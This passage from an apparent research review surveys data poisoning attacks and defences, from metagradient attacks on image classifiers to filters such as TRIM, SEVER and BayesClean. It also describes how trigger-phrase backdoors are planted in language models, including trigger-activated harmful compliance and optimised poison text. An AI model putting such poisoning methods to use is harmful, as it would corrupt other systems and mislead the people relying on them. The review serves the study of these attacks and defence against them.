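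$$k\log_k T \;\text{ stored states} \qquad\text{and}\qquad 1+\log_k T \;\text{ training runs.}$$

A larger $k$ uses more memory and less time. For example, twelve passes through 40,000 images in batches of 250 take 1,920 steps. With $k=2$, REPLAY stores about 22 states and repeats the training about 11 times. With $k=44$, it stores about 88 states and repeats the training twice.

Each replay has to reproduce the original run exactly, so the attacker fixes the order of the data, the random crops and flips, and every other source of randomness. The result is the exact derivative of that particular run, apart from rounding error. The method still takes a lot of compute, because the attacker needs a new metagradient after every change to the poisoned points, and each metagradient requires several more training runs.

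### Why exact gradients can be useless

Engstrom and colleagues found that the exact metagradients of ordinary training were often infinite and generally did not help optimisation. One reason may be that each step of the backward recursion multiplies the running derivative by $(I-\eta H_t)$, where $H_t$ is the Hessian and $\eta$ the step size. If a typical step enlarged the derivative by only 1%, 1,920 steps would enlarge it about 200 million times. Even if such a derivative is correct for an infinitesimal change to a pixel, it can mispredict the effect of any change large enough to matter.

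Gradient ascent works when the derivative changes slowly from one point to the next. Engstrom and colleagues call a training routine with this property metasmooth, and they test for it by training three times: on the original data, on data shifted slightly in a random direction, and on data shifted twice as far. Let $\Delta_j$ be the change in parameter $j$ over the first shift, $\Delta'_j$ the change over the second, and $d_j$ the size of the total change. The score is

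$$\hat S=\frac{\sum_j d_j\,\operatorname{sign}(\Delta_j)\,\operatorname{sign}(\Delta'_j)}{\sum_j d_j}.$$

The score is 1 if every parameter keeps its direction and −1 if every parameter reverses. If the parameters responsible for 80% of the total change keep their direction and the rest reverse, the score is 0.6.

Engstrom and colleagues then tried combinations of changes to a ResNet-9, a small relative of ResNet-18, and measured the score for each. Training became smoother when they widened the network, scaled down its final output, or moved batch normalisation, which rescales the values inside a network, ahead of the nonlinear functions. For the poisoning test, they also replaced max pooling, which keeps only the largest value in each small patch, with averaging. The derivative of max pooling jumps whenever a different value becomes the largest.

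The smoothest versions were nearly as accurate as the most accurate ones. Smoothness also strongly predicted how far metagradients could raise the validation loss. But an attacker does not control the victim's network, so in a real attack the metasmooth version could only serve as a surrogate.

### The poisoning test

Engstrom and colleagues divided CIFAR-10 into 40,000 training images, 10,000 validation images and 10,000 test images. The attack altered 1,000 of the training images, or 2.5%, by repeatedly adjusting them in the direction that raised the validation loss. Before each adjustment, it trained a new network from random parameters on newly shuffled data, so the poisoned images could not depend on one particular initialisation.

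Test accuracy fell from 92.4% to 78%, a drop almost six times the poisoning budget. For comparison, a single-layer network trained on the clean data reaches 83%. When Engstrom and colleagues trained an ordinary, non-metasmooth version of the network with the same poisoned data, accuracy fell from 92.8% to 82.6%, about 70% of the original drop. However, the two versions were still similar, and the attacker knew the other 39,000 training images.

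Gradient Canceling, previously the strongest attack of this kind, lowered accuracy by less than one point under the same pixel limits. Lu and colleagues had reported that it lowered CIFAR-10 accuracy by 13.73 points, with poisoned points equal to 3% of the clean set and no limits on the pixels. Engstrom and colleagues attribute the discrepancy to their requirement that poisoned points be valid images. That probably explains much of the difference, but in Lu and colleagues' own MNIST tests, clipping the images reduced Gradient Canceling's effect by only about 40% to 50%. The two CIFAR-10 experiments also used different networks, and one added poisoned points while the other replaced clean ones.

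Some of the advantage may also come from the labels. Gradient Canceling originally left labels unchanged, whereas the metagradient attack could change them to any probability distribution over the ten classes, such as 60% cat and 40% lorry. A dataset that stores one class per image could not hold such a label. Engstrom and colleagues do not report how much damage the attack does with the labels fixed, so the contribution of the full-length gradient alone is unknown.

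The poisoned data only needed pixel values in the normal range and valid labels. The images did not have to stay close to the originals, and the labels did not have to be plausible. The experiment included neither a filter nor a human check, so it did not test whether the data that caused the 14-point drop would get past either.

### Images that imitate malicious gradients

An attacker who can respond during training can do even more harm. In distributed training, a malicious participant may send the server an arbitrary gradient instead of data, and researchers already knew this could ruin a model. Bouaziz, El-Mhamdi and Usunier (2024), in *Inverting Gradient Attacks Makes Powerful Data Poisoning*, asked whether poisoned images could have the same effect.

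The attacker sees the model's current weights at every training step and uses a separate sample of data to estimate the gradient that clean examples will produce. The attacker then chooses a malicious gradient and searches for images and labels that produce something close to it. This search, called gradient inversion, comes from privacy attacks, which reconstruct private images from the gradients that participants share. A privacy attacker knows that a solution exists because a real image produced the gradient, but a poisoning attacker may choose a gradient that no image can produce. Many such gradients exist because a CIFAR-10 image has only 3,072 values, far fewer than most networks have parameters.

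Bouaziz and colleagues tried to imitate three malicious gradients with poisoned images that made up 1% of each batch. Two of them, meant to reverse or stall training, slowed it only slightly. The third shifts the average clean gradient by a chosen multiple of its spread. It made three out of four runs diverge on a small convolutional network trained with plain stochastic gradient descent, which Bouaziz and colleagues describe as a fall to random-level performance.

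The result depended heavily on the optimiser. Adam, a popular alternative, rescales each update, which keeps training from diverging so abruptly. With 1% of each batch poisoned, the best validation accuracy under Adam fell only from 67.1% to 66.3%. With 20% poisoned, it fell to 62.1%, and the network took 22 epochs to reach that peak instead of four. Sending the malicious gradients directly, also at 1%, reduced the same network to guessing, so images could reproduce only part of the effect. The attack also weakened when the poisoned images had to stay close to genuine ones.

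The 1% here is not comparable to Engstrom and colleagues' 2.5%, because their attacker supplied 1,000 images once, before training, while this one makes new images for every batch. Over 50 epochs, 1% of each batch adds up to about half as many poisoned images as there are clean ones. The attacker must also read the model's weights throughout training. Bouaziz and colleagues present this as a worst case, chosen to give poisoning the same opportunities as a gradient attack. It does not describe someone who plants images on the web and waits for them to be used in training.

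### Switching off neurons

Gradient inversion can also produce poisoned points before training starts. In *Let the Neurons Die*, Li, Qiu and colleagues (2026) used it to exploit a weakness of the rectified linear unit (ReLU), a common component that outputs its input when that is positive and zero otherwise. If a neuron's input is negative for every training example, its output and gradient are both zero, so it stops learning.

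Li and colleagues first damaged a local copy of the network, either by training it on genuine examples in a harmful order or by rearranging its weights to concentrate the negative ones. They then computed images whose gradients matched a reference gradient in that damaged state and added these images to the training set. The victim started from its own random parameters and shuffled the data.

On MNIST, the attack added 200 images that all had the same label, equal to 0.33% of the clean set. After five epochs, a small fully connected network was 86–88% accurate in most conditions, compared with about 96% after clean training. Gradient Canceling had lowered a fully connected network's accuracy by 6.10 points with nine times that proportion of added data and no limits on pixel values. Changing only the order of the training data had a much smaller effect. Moving 100 chosen examples to the front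 of the training set reduced accuracy from 95.93% to 95.04%.

The short training time may account for much of the difference. Lu and colleagues measured accuracy at the end of normal training, while some of Li and colleagues' networks were already recovering within five epochs. When the poisoned images carried the label 9, accuracy ended close to the clean level in both versions of the attack. It also recovered when they added 2,000 images spread across all ten labels, ten times the usual number. The other networks might have recovered with more training.

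Each condition was also run only once, on one small network whose design the attacker knew. Each digit makes up roughly a tenth of the test images, so networks that lost nine or ten points of accuracy may have stopped recognising one digit instead of getting worse at all of them. Overall accuracy cannot distinguish the two.

### World models

*Stealthy World Model Manipulation via Data Poisoning* (Hu, Sun and Zheng, 2026) applies the bilevel approach to world models, which predict how an agent's surroundings will change after each possible action. The agent plans with these predictions, so poisoned data harm it by making bad plans look good. Hu and colleagues considered it intractable to differentiate through the whole process and split the problem in two, much as Gradient Canceling does. They first searched for a harmful world model close to the real dynamics, then used gradient matching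 to alter recorded outcomes so that fine-tuning would move the victim towards it. With up to 10% of 5,000 records altered in place, a simulated running dog's average score fell from 637 to 478 and a walking humanoid's from 868 to 775, but a running cheetah's fell by only 4%. The humanoid's score fell to 307 when the harmful model was installed directly, so most of the intended harm was lost when the attacker could only alter data. On two of the twelve tasks, random alterations lowered the score at least as much as the optimised ones. A detector that looked for implausible records did little better than chance on the two tasks with reported figures at the main setting. In the main experiments, the attacker knows the victim's weights.

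### Language models: a number of documents, not a percentage

Engstrom and colleagues also computed metagradients for Gemma-2B, a language model with two billion parameters. They used the metagradients to choose fine-tuning data, which raised accuracy on two benchmarks by 1.3 and 1.5 points. They did not test poisoning on this model. The main evidence on poisoning language models comes from experiments that used no optimisation.

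The largest of these, *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025), was a collaboration that included the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute. The team trained 72 language models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters. As is usual, the larger models trained on more text, about 20 tokens (words or pieces of words) per parameter in the main runs. The team mixed 100, 250 or 500 documents containing a trigger phrase followed by gibberish into this text, to create a backdoor that would make a model produce gibberish whenever the trigger appeared.

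The backdoor worked at every model size with 250 poisoned documents, but not with 100. Souly and colleagues measured success by how much adding the trigger to a prompt raised perplexity, a measure of how unpredictable text is. A rise of 50 meant noticeably degraded text, and with 250 or 500 documents the rise exceeded 200 by the end of training. The attacker needed the same number of documents for the smallest and largest models, although 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training tokens for the smallest and only 0.00016% for the largest.

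By contrast, several indiscriminate attacks on image classifiers weakened as the training set grew. This is probably because clean images directly counteract an attack on general accuracy, whereas clean text almost never contains the trigger, so adding more of it does little to make the model unlearn the response. Souly and colleagues add that larger models learn more from each example, which may offset the dilution of the poison.

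The researchers found the same pattern with other behaviours and at another stage of training. In one test, they resumed training Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters, and taught it to switch from English to German after a trigger. Success depended mainly on how many poisoned examples the model had seen, even when their share of the data varied from 0.1% to 5%. In another test, they fine-tuned two older chat models, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and GPT-3.5 Turbo, to comply with harmful requests that contained a trigger. For Llama, raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 had little effect on how many poisoned ones were needed.

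These results do not amount to a complete attack on a released product. Further training on clean text slowly weakened the language-switching backdoor. Souly and colleagues did not test whether a backdoor planted in pre-training survives the later training that makes a model helpful and safe, and they call earlier findings on that question inconclusive. They also chose simple, easily measured behaviours, and more complicated ones might need more documents.

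*A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* (2026) gives another reason not to treat 250 as a universal figure. In its experiments, the relation between the amount of poison and its effect changed during training, and sensitivity depended on both the stage of training and model size. These experiments also used unoptimised poison, either random text or answers in the wrong language.

### What optimisation adds for text

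Text is harder to optimise than images because words, unlike pixel values, cannot be changed by small amounts. *Winter Soldier* (Bouaziz, Usunier and colleagues, 2025) instead assigns each position in a poisoned text a probability for every token in the vocabulary. These probabilities can change gradually, so gradient matching can optimise them, and the method then draws the actual tokens from them.

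Their purpose was defensive. To find out whether somebody has trained a model on her dataset, the owner chooses a secret prompt and response made of random tokens. She then computes texts whose training gradient points in the same direction as the gradient of the secret pair. A model trained on these texts should learn to give the secret response when given the prompt, although the pair never appears in the data. An attacker could use the same method to plant something harmful.

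Bouaziz and colleagues tested the method on models with 135 million to 1.4 billion parameters, each trained from a different random start than the model used to compute the poison. They checked whether the secret tokens were among the model's 20 most likely predictions, which happens by chance about 0.04% of the time for any one token. With poisoned text making up less than 0.005% of all tokens, the largest model gave the secret responses so often that the probability of this happening by chance was about $10^{-55}$. Scores on standard benchmarks did not change noticeably. The poison also transferred between models of different sizes, but the owner had to know which tokeniser (the component that splits text into tokens) the other party would use.

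Optimisation beat a simpler indirect method that scattered pairs of tokens from the secret through random text. On a model with 360 million parameters, the probability of a coincidence was as low as $10^{-14}$ for the optimised texts and $10^{-4}$ at best for the scattered pairs. Inserting the secret prompt and response directly into the training data worked better than either method, so the experiments do not show that optimisation lets an attacker use less poison than plain insertion. Unlike plain insertion, however, optimisation can teach a model a response that a search of the training data would not find and that a rule against repeating training text verbatim would not block.

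To do this, the owner must first train a comparable language model and then compute the poison on it, whereas Souly and colleagues' documents required neither step. No experiment has compared optimised and simple documents on the same backdoor at the scale of Souly and colleagues' models. Souly and colleagues cite *Winter Soldier* as a reason developers cannot rely on data filtering alone, but its optimised text is currently a conspicuous jumble of words, and an off-the-shelf quality classifier rated every poisoned sample as low quality.

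## Why some poisoned data passes filters, and which defences catch it, 2017–2026

An off-the-shelf quality filter caught all the optimised text in *Winter Soldier*, while a distance-based filter rejected pGAN's digits less often than genuine ones. Whether poisoned data passes a filter depends mostly on what the filter measures and whether the attacker accounted for filtering when generating the data.

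### Two ways to catch a poisoned point

Carnerero-Cano and colleagues distinguish between data-based and model-based filters. A data-based filter uses only the data and flags a point that lies far from the genuine examples, for instance from its nearest neighbours or its class average. A model-based filter flags a point with an unusual effect on training, either because the model fits it badly or because its gradient causes a large change in the parameters.

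The line fitted to (1, 1) and (2, 2) shows how the two can disagree. Each row of the table adds one point and refits the line. Errors are vertical distances from the new line.

| Added point | Distance to nearest genuine point | Fitted slope | Error of the added point | Largest error of a genuine point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (10, 10) | 11.3 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| (10, −10) | 14.2 | −0.90 | 0.95 | 3.81 |
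| (1, −2) | 3 | 0.5 | 2.5 | 1 |
| (2, 1.5) | 0.5 | 0.89 | 0.28 | 0.22 |

The point (10, 10) is harmless, but a distance filter would probably discard it. The point (10, −10) makes the fitted line slope downwards, and a distance filter would catch it easily. A filter that removes points with large errors would instead discard the genuine point (2, 2), because the poisoned point has pulled the line towards itself. The poisoned point's error relative to the clean line is 20, but the defender doesn't have the clean line. The last point hardly stands out on either measure, and it does the least damage of the three harmful points.

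### Filters against attacks that ignore them

The early bilevel attacks required only that poisoned points have valid feature values, so many of the points ended up far from the genuine data. *Detection of Adversarial Training Examples in Poisoning Attacks through Anomaly Detection* (Paudice, Muñoz-González and colleagues, 2018) describes a defence that uses this distance to detect them. The defender checks some data by hand, trains an outlier detector on the trusted examples of each class, and sets a threshold that keeps, say, 99% of genuine points. The detector then screens all new training data.

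They tested the defence against a version of Xiao and colleagues' attack on the LASSO. The attacker knew the training data and the learning algorithm. The classifier trained on 200 emails from Spambase or 800 MNIST images of the digits 1 and 7. The table gives the average test error over ten random splits, with poisoning budgets as shares of the clean set. The filter shown measures the distance from each point to the nearest of 20 randomly chosen trusted examples.

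| Dataset and defence | No poison | 5% | 10% | 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spambase, no filter | 11.2% | 16.0% | 17.4% | 19.5% |
| Spambase, filter | 11.3% | 11.3% | 11.4% | 11.6% |
| MNIST 1 and 7, no filter | 3.7% | 8.7% | 21.0% | 39.1% |
| MNIST 1 and 7, filter | 3.9% | 6.2% | 7.2% | 7.0% |

The filter removed nearly all the damage on Spambase. On MNIST it prevented a collapse, but about half of the extra error remained at a poisoning budget of 5%. Among the detectors, the one that estimates how densely points are packed gave the lowest error on Spambase but the highest on MNIST, probably because density is hard to estimate with 784 features.

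Paudice and colleagues gave the defender as many trusted examples as there were clean training examples. A developer with that much trusted data could train on that data alone. The researchers argue that curating a small fraction of a large dataset is realistic, but their experiments don't show how well the filter works with a small trusted set.

Filtering reversed the ranking of the optimised attack and random label flips. Without the filter, flips equal to 20% of the Spambase training set raised the error to 18.0%, slightly less than the optimised attack did. With the filter, the error was 14.9% after the flips and 11.6% after the optimised attack. A flipped email has ordinary features, so it tends to lie closer to the genuine examples of its new class than an optimised point does. The strongest attack against an undefended model may therefore be weaker than others in practice.

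### Bounding the damage that gets through

A filter that stops known attacks may still fail against a better one. Steinhardt, Koh and Liang (2017), in *Certified Defenses for Data Poisoning Attacks*, looked for an upper limit on the damage any attack could do. Their defender discards every point outside an accepted region $\mathcal F$ and trains on the rest.

Suppose that all the poisoned points lie inside $\mathcal F$. No point has a negative loss, so the trained model's loss on the clean data is at most its loss on the clean and poisoned data together. Training minimises that combined loss, so any other model $\theta$ would have at least as large a combined loss. The worst poisoned points for a fixed $\theta$ all sit where its loss is highest within $\mathcal F$. With $n$ clean points and a budget of $\varepsilon$ as a share of the clean set, this gives

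$$\frac{1}{n}L(D_{\text{tr}},\theta^*) \;\le\; \frac{1}{n}L(D_{\text{tr}},\theta)+\varepsilon\max_{(x,y)\in\mathcal F}\ell(\theta;x,y),$$

where $\theta^*$ is the trained model and $\ell$ the loss on one point. Any choice of $\theta$ gives a valid bound, so the algorithm searches for the one that gives the lowest. At each step it finds the accepted point with the highest loss and adjusts $\theta$ to reduce the bound. The points it finds along the way also form an attack. If the loss is convex and $\mathcal F$ is fixed, the gap between the attack's combined loss and the bound shrinks as the dataset grows.

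Suppose the filter in the fitted-line example accepts any point up to 0.5 above or below the clean line. If the loss is half the squared error, the clean line has zero loss on the genuine points and at most 0.125 on each accepted point. Five poisoned points therefore cannot raise the refitted line's loss on the genuine points above 0.625. The worst five points raise it to only 0.156, so the bound is loose.

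Steinhardt and colleagues first tested filters that used the true class averages, which no real defender knows. These filters discard points that are too far from their class average, either in straight-line distance or along the line joining the two averages. They trained SVMs on MNIST images of 1s and 7s and on the dog and fish photographs that Koh and Liang had used. Even when the number of poisoned points equalled 30% of the clean set, none of the attacks they tried raised the error above 4% on either dataset, compared with certified limits of 7% and 10%.

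Text was far easier to poison. On IMDB, a collection of 25,000 reviews labelled positive or negative, adding 3% poisoned data raised the error from 12% to 23%, even with the ideal filter. The reviews have 89,527 word features, many of them irrelevant, and the class averages lie close together, so an attacker can move a point in many directions without the filter rejecting it.

The filters also weakened when the defender estimated the class averages from the poisoned data, because the poisoned points shifted those averages and, with them, the region the filters accepted. At a 30% budget, the error reached 40% on the digits and 22% on the photographs, up from about 1% on each. At budgets up to 5%, both image datasets remained safe.

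The certificates hold only if loss on the training data is close to loss on new data and if discarding genuine outliers hardly changes the model. The calculation also requires clean data. Steinhardt and colleagues therefore recommend it for judging a defence at the design stage, not as a guarantee for a deployed model. The upper bounds that Costa and colleagues computed for logistic regression in 2026 assume instead that the defender has no filter and the attacker only has to stay within the range of the clean features.

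### The filter as a constraint on the attacker

The same three researchers then attacked filters that a defender could really build. In the bilevel problem of Koh, Steinhardt and Liang (2018), in *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses*, the attacker may choose only points that the filter would accept:

$$\max_{D_p\subseteq\mathcal F}\; L(D_{\text{test}},\theta^*)\quad\text{subject to}\quad \theta^*\in\arg\min_\theta L(D_{\text{tr}}\cup D_p,\theta).$$

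The accepted region $\mathcal F$ depends on both the clean and the poisoned data. If the filter uses class averages, a small budget of poisoned points barely changes the region, so the attacker can treat it as fixed. With other filters, such as those based on nearest neighbours, a few points can change the region, and the attacker can evade the filter by placing the poisoned points close together.

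Koh and colleagues proved that an attack on a two-class SVM or logistic regression model can concentrate its points without losing power. If the filter accepts a fixed, convex region for each class, copies of two points, one per class, can produce any model that a more varied set of the same size could produce. The proof allows fractional copies. Removing exact duplicates is not an adequate defence, because near-duplicates have almost the same effect.

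Researchers tested one poisoning attack against five filters, run one at a time, and required it to succeed against all five. The filters judged each point by its distance to the class average, its position along the line between the averages, its distance to neighbours, its loss under a preliminary model, or its distance from the main directions in which the data vary. Each filter discarded 5% of each class. Adding poisoned data equal to 3% of the clean set still raised an SVM's error from 3% to 24% on Enron, a collection of 4,137 training emails, and from 12% to 29% on IMDB. Earlier attacks that ignored filters failed against them.

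Computing poisoned points that satisfy a filter's constraints can be slow. On the Enron dataset, an attack that followed the hypergradient took 286 minutes to reach an error of 17%. Another attack took 27 seconds without a graphics processor. It chose a harmful model in advance, then looked for points that the filter would accept and whose gradients would cancel those of the clean data. Gradient Canceling later applied the same condition to neural networks. Poisoned points need not have a large loss, because an attacker who fixes the model in advance can predict roughly which model training will produce and choose only points that this model fits well.

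These figures describe a worst case, because the attacker knew the clean training data, the test data and the training procedure. The models were linear, and each poisoned email was a list of word counts that might not match any readable message, so a human reader might catch poisoned emails that the automatic filters missed. A filter that looks for points packed too closely together might also catch them. Gulciftci and Gursoy tested their own filters of this kind, but only against Beta Poisoning.

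### The price of concealment

Evading a filter limits how far an attacker can shift the fitted line. Suppose again that the filter rejects any point more than 0.5 from the clean line. One poisoned point at (2, 1.5) lowers the slope from 1 to 0.89, and five copies lower it to 0.8. Each further copy has a smaller effect. The slope can't fall below 0.75, however many copies the attacker adds, because a line with that slope passes through the poisoned point.

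An attacker with more points does better by placing them nearer the origin, where each point has less influence but a gap of 0.5 corresponds to a larger change in slope.

| Poisoned points | Distance below clean line | Fitted slope |
|---|---|---|
| 1 at (1, −2) | 3 | 0.5 |
| 1 at (2, 1.5) | 0.5 | 0.89 |
| 5 at (2, 1.5) | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| 5 at (1, 0.5) | 0.5 | 0.75 |
| 20 at (0.5, 0) | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 80 at (0.25, −0.25) | 0.5 | 0 |

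Under the filter, the attacker needs at least 20 points to match the damage from one undisguised point, and flattening the line takes 80. Doubling the change in slope requires four times as many points. The filter therefore doesn't cap the total damage, but it limits how much an attacker can do with only a few examples.

The line has one adjustable parameter, so the attacker has few ways to conceal the poisoned points. Koh and colleagues' results on text show that a concealed attack can need far less poisoned data when there are thousands of features, since 3% was enough.

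### Damage and detection as two objectives

A hard constraint requires the attacker to know the filter and roughly where its threshold lies. In their 2026 work on regression, Carnerero-Cano and colleagues replaced it with a penalty that needs no such knowledge. The attacker maximises

$$(1-\alpha)\,L(D_{\text{val}},\theta^*)-\alpha\,R(D_p),$$

where $R$ is the risk of detection and $\alpha$ the stealth weight, as in pGAN. (The paper itself uses $\alpha$ for the weight on damage, the reverse of the usage here.) The model $\theta^*$ still comes from training on the poisoned data, so this remains a bilevel problem, and the researchers solved it by unrolling 30 to 100 training steps. They also rescaled the two objectives, because otherwise the larger one dominates and a small change in the stealth weight makes the poisoned points jump from obvious outliers to ordinary-looking data.

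The risk function starts from the line fitted to clean data. It multiplies the poisoned points' loss under that line shifted up by $\sigma$ by their loss under the line shifted down by $\sigma$, where $\sigma$ is the typical scatter of genuine points around the line. For a single point at a vertical distance $r$ from the clean line, this works out as

$$R=\tfrac14\,(r^2-\sigma^2)^2.$$

The risk is zero at a distance of exactly $\sigma$ and rises steeply beyond it. It is therefore lower for points at the edge of the normal scatter than for points on the line, which would do no damage. For several points, the risk is zero only if they all lie on the same side of the line, where their errors add up instead of largely cancelling like genuine errors, which fall on both sides.

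Carnerero-Cano and colleagues tested the attack on four datasets, covering loan interest rates, heart disease, Boston house prices and household appliance energy use. The training sets ranged from 253 examples for the houses to 9,868 for the appliances. They attacked linear regression on all four, and a small neural network with two hidden layers on the loan and heart data. Poisoned points replaced genuine ones and made up up to 45% of the total. They defend such high shares by pointing out that a company often buys its sensors from a few suppliers, so one vulnerability can expose many devices.

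Without a defence, test error was highest at a stealth weight of 0 and lower at each higher weight, as expected if concealment reduces the damage. The neural networks had larger errors than linear regression.

### When a defence is worse than none

The researchers then added three defences to the poisoned models. TRIM searches for the training points that a model fits best and trains only on those. SEVER, which had somewhat weakened the total-gradient attack on image classifiers, removes points with unusual gradients. Huber regression keeps every point but limits the influence of those with large errors. All three rely on poisoned points having larger errors or stronger gradients than genuine ones.

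The assumption can fail even in the two-point example. Adding one poisoned point at (2, 1.5) gives a fitted slope of 0.89. The poisoned point has the largest error, so a filter that discards the worst-fitting point restores the clean line. Adding a second copy of the poisoned point lowers the slope to 0.85. The genuine point (2, 2) then has the largest error, at 0.31 against 0.19 for each poisoned point. The filter discards it, and the refitted slope drops to 0.78, which is further from the clean line than the slope without filtering.

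The results on the real datasets were similar. At a stealth weight of 0.9, most of the defences raised the test error above that of the unprotected model. Some did so even at a stealth weight of 0, helping only when poisoned points made up a small share of the data, for example below 15%. Huber regression performed poorly on every dataset except appliances. On the loan data, the defences did worse overall for neural networks than for linear models. The attacker had not designed the poisoned points against any of these defences.

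The test settings exaggerate the problem somewhat. Defences such as TRIM and SEVER must be given the number of points to reject in advance, and Carnerero-Cano and colleagues had them reject 40% in every test because the attacks poisoned up to 45% of the data. When only 10% is poisoned, a filter that rejects 40% must discard at least a third of the genuine points, even if it finds all the poisoned ones. A developer who expected less poison would have the filter reject fewer points and so lose less genuine data. But developers don't know the poisoned share, and if they guess too low, the filter lets more poison through.

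### BayesClean

Carnerero-Cano and colleagues' own defence, BayesClean, doesn't require that guess. It uses Bayesian linear regression, which gives each prediction a mean and a variance instead of a single value. For an input $x$, the variance is

$$\sigma_*^2(x)=\frac{1}{\beta}+x^\top\Sigma\,x.$$

The term $1/\beta$ is the noise estimated from the data, and the other term reflects uncertainty about the model's parameters, whose covariance matrix is $\Sigma$. BayesClean rejects points whose values lie too many standard deviations from the mean prediction. Poisoned points that don't follow the genuine pattern tend to increase the estimated noise and so widen the accepted band. The wider band keeps genuine points that a filter with a preset quota would have rejected, but it can also admit more poisoned points.

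In an artificial example, TRIM began to miss poisoned points when they reached about 24% of the data, even though it was given their exact number. BayesClean still worked at 30%. On the real datasets, TRIM, SEVER and another defence called Proda mostly did well at low shares of poison and badly at high ones. BayesClean's benefit was steadier, and it beat most of the other defences once the poisoned share passed 20–30%, even against stealthy attacks. Against small, undisguised attacks, it was only competitive with them.

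BayesClean also did reasonably well on the neural networks, although its filter assumes a linear relationship. The networks were harder to defend overall, and they more often performed worse with a defence than without one.

The method sets aside a middle band of points for a person to inspect, but the experiments rejected these too, so the cut-off was only half a standard deviation from the mean. If genuine errors follow a normal distribution and the variance estimate is right, that discards about 62% of the genuine data. The share in the experiments may have been different, because the rule printed in the paper compares absolute values in a way that doesn't match its description. A developer with a small dataset, such as 253 houses, might not accept losing that much data.

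The test may also have favoured the defence. The attack's risk function draws points towards a distance of one standard deviation from the clean line, well outside a cut-off of half a standard deviation, at least until poisoning shifts the model or inflates its variance too far. The same group designed the attack and the defence, and did not test an attack that takes BayesClean into account. TRIM and SEVER also looked effective until attackers began to consider detection.

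### Stronger regularisation

Developers can also try to limit the damage from poisoned points without finding them. One method is regularisation, which penalises large parameters and so reduces the influence of any single example. But Koh and colleagues warn that a stronger penalty can make a model more vulnerable. A heavily penalised model has to compromise between the poisoned points and the genuine ones, whereas a more flexible model may fit a small group of poisoned points without changing its other predictions.

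In the line example, a penalty of $\tfrac{\lambda}{2}w^2$ changes the fitted slope from $\sum xy/\sum x^2$ to $\sum xy/(\sum x^2+\lambda)$. A poisoned point at (1, 4) raises the slope to 1.5, and a penalty with $\lambda=3$ brings it back to 1. A poisoned point at (1, −2) lowers the slope to 0.5, and the same penalty lowers it further, to 0.33. The penalty always pulls the slope towards zero, so it helps against attacks that make the slope too large but worsens the effect of those that make it too small.

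A developer with a few trusted points on the true line could tell the two cases apart and would choose a penalty of 3 in one and no penalty in the other. Without trusted points, a developer who judged each penalty by how well the line fitted the poisoned data would choose no penalty in both cases. Paudice and colleagues noted in 2018 that poisoned points affect a penalty chosen from the data and that no attack had yet accounted for this.

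In 2021, Carnerero-Cano and colleagues attacked logistic regression models while letting the regularisation penalty adjust to the poisoned data, and found that this partly offset the attack. They argued that studies with a fixed penalty had made models look more fragile than they are. Their later study, *Hyperparameter Learning Under Data Poisoning*, treats the attack and the choice of penalty as one bilevel problem with several objectives. The 2026 regression experiments did not test this defence, because cross-validation on clean data gave such a small penalty for those datasets that the researchers set it to zero.

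### Trusted reference data

Several of these defences work better when the developer has some data that the attacker cannot alter. In Steinhardt and colleagues' tests with a 30% poisoning budget, an ideal filter protected the digit classifier, but a filter fitted to the poisoned data did not. A filter fitted to trusted data approximates the ideal one because poisoned points cannot shift the averages it uses.

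When poisoned points lie close to genuine ones, as pGAN's digits did, a fixed reference doesn't help a distance filter catch them. A developer can instead use the trusted data to measure the harm they do. DUTI, a method from 2018, looks for the training points that most influence a model's error on trusted examples. An indiscriminate attack has to raise the error on genuine data to succeed, so a poisoned point can stand out on this measure even if it looks ordinary.

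Carnerero-Cano and colleagues gave DUTI a trusted set about 3% as large as the training set, which BayesClean and TRIM did not have. DUTI generally performed well against their attacks but did poorly on the Boston housing data, where the trusted set had only eight examples. With so few examples, measurements of harm are noisy, and the developer may need to check many more by hand before the method becomes reliable.
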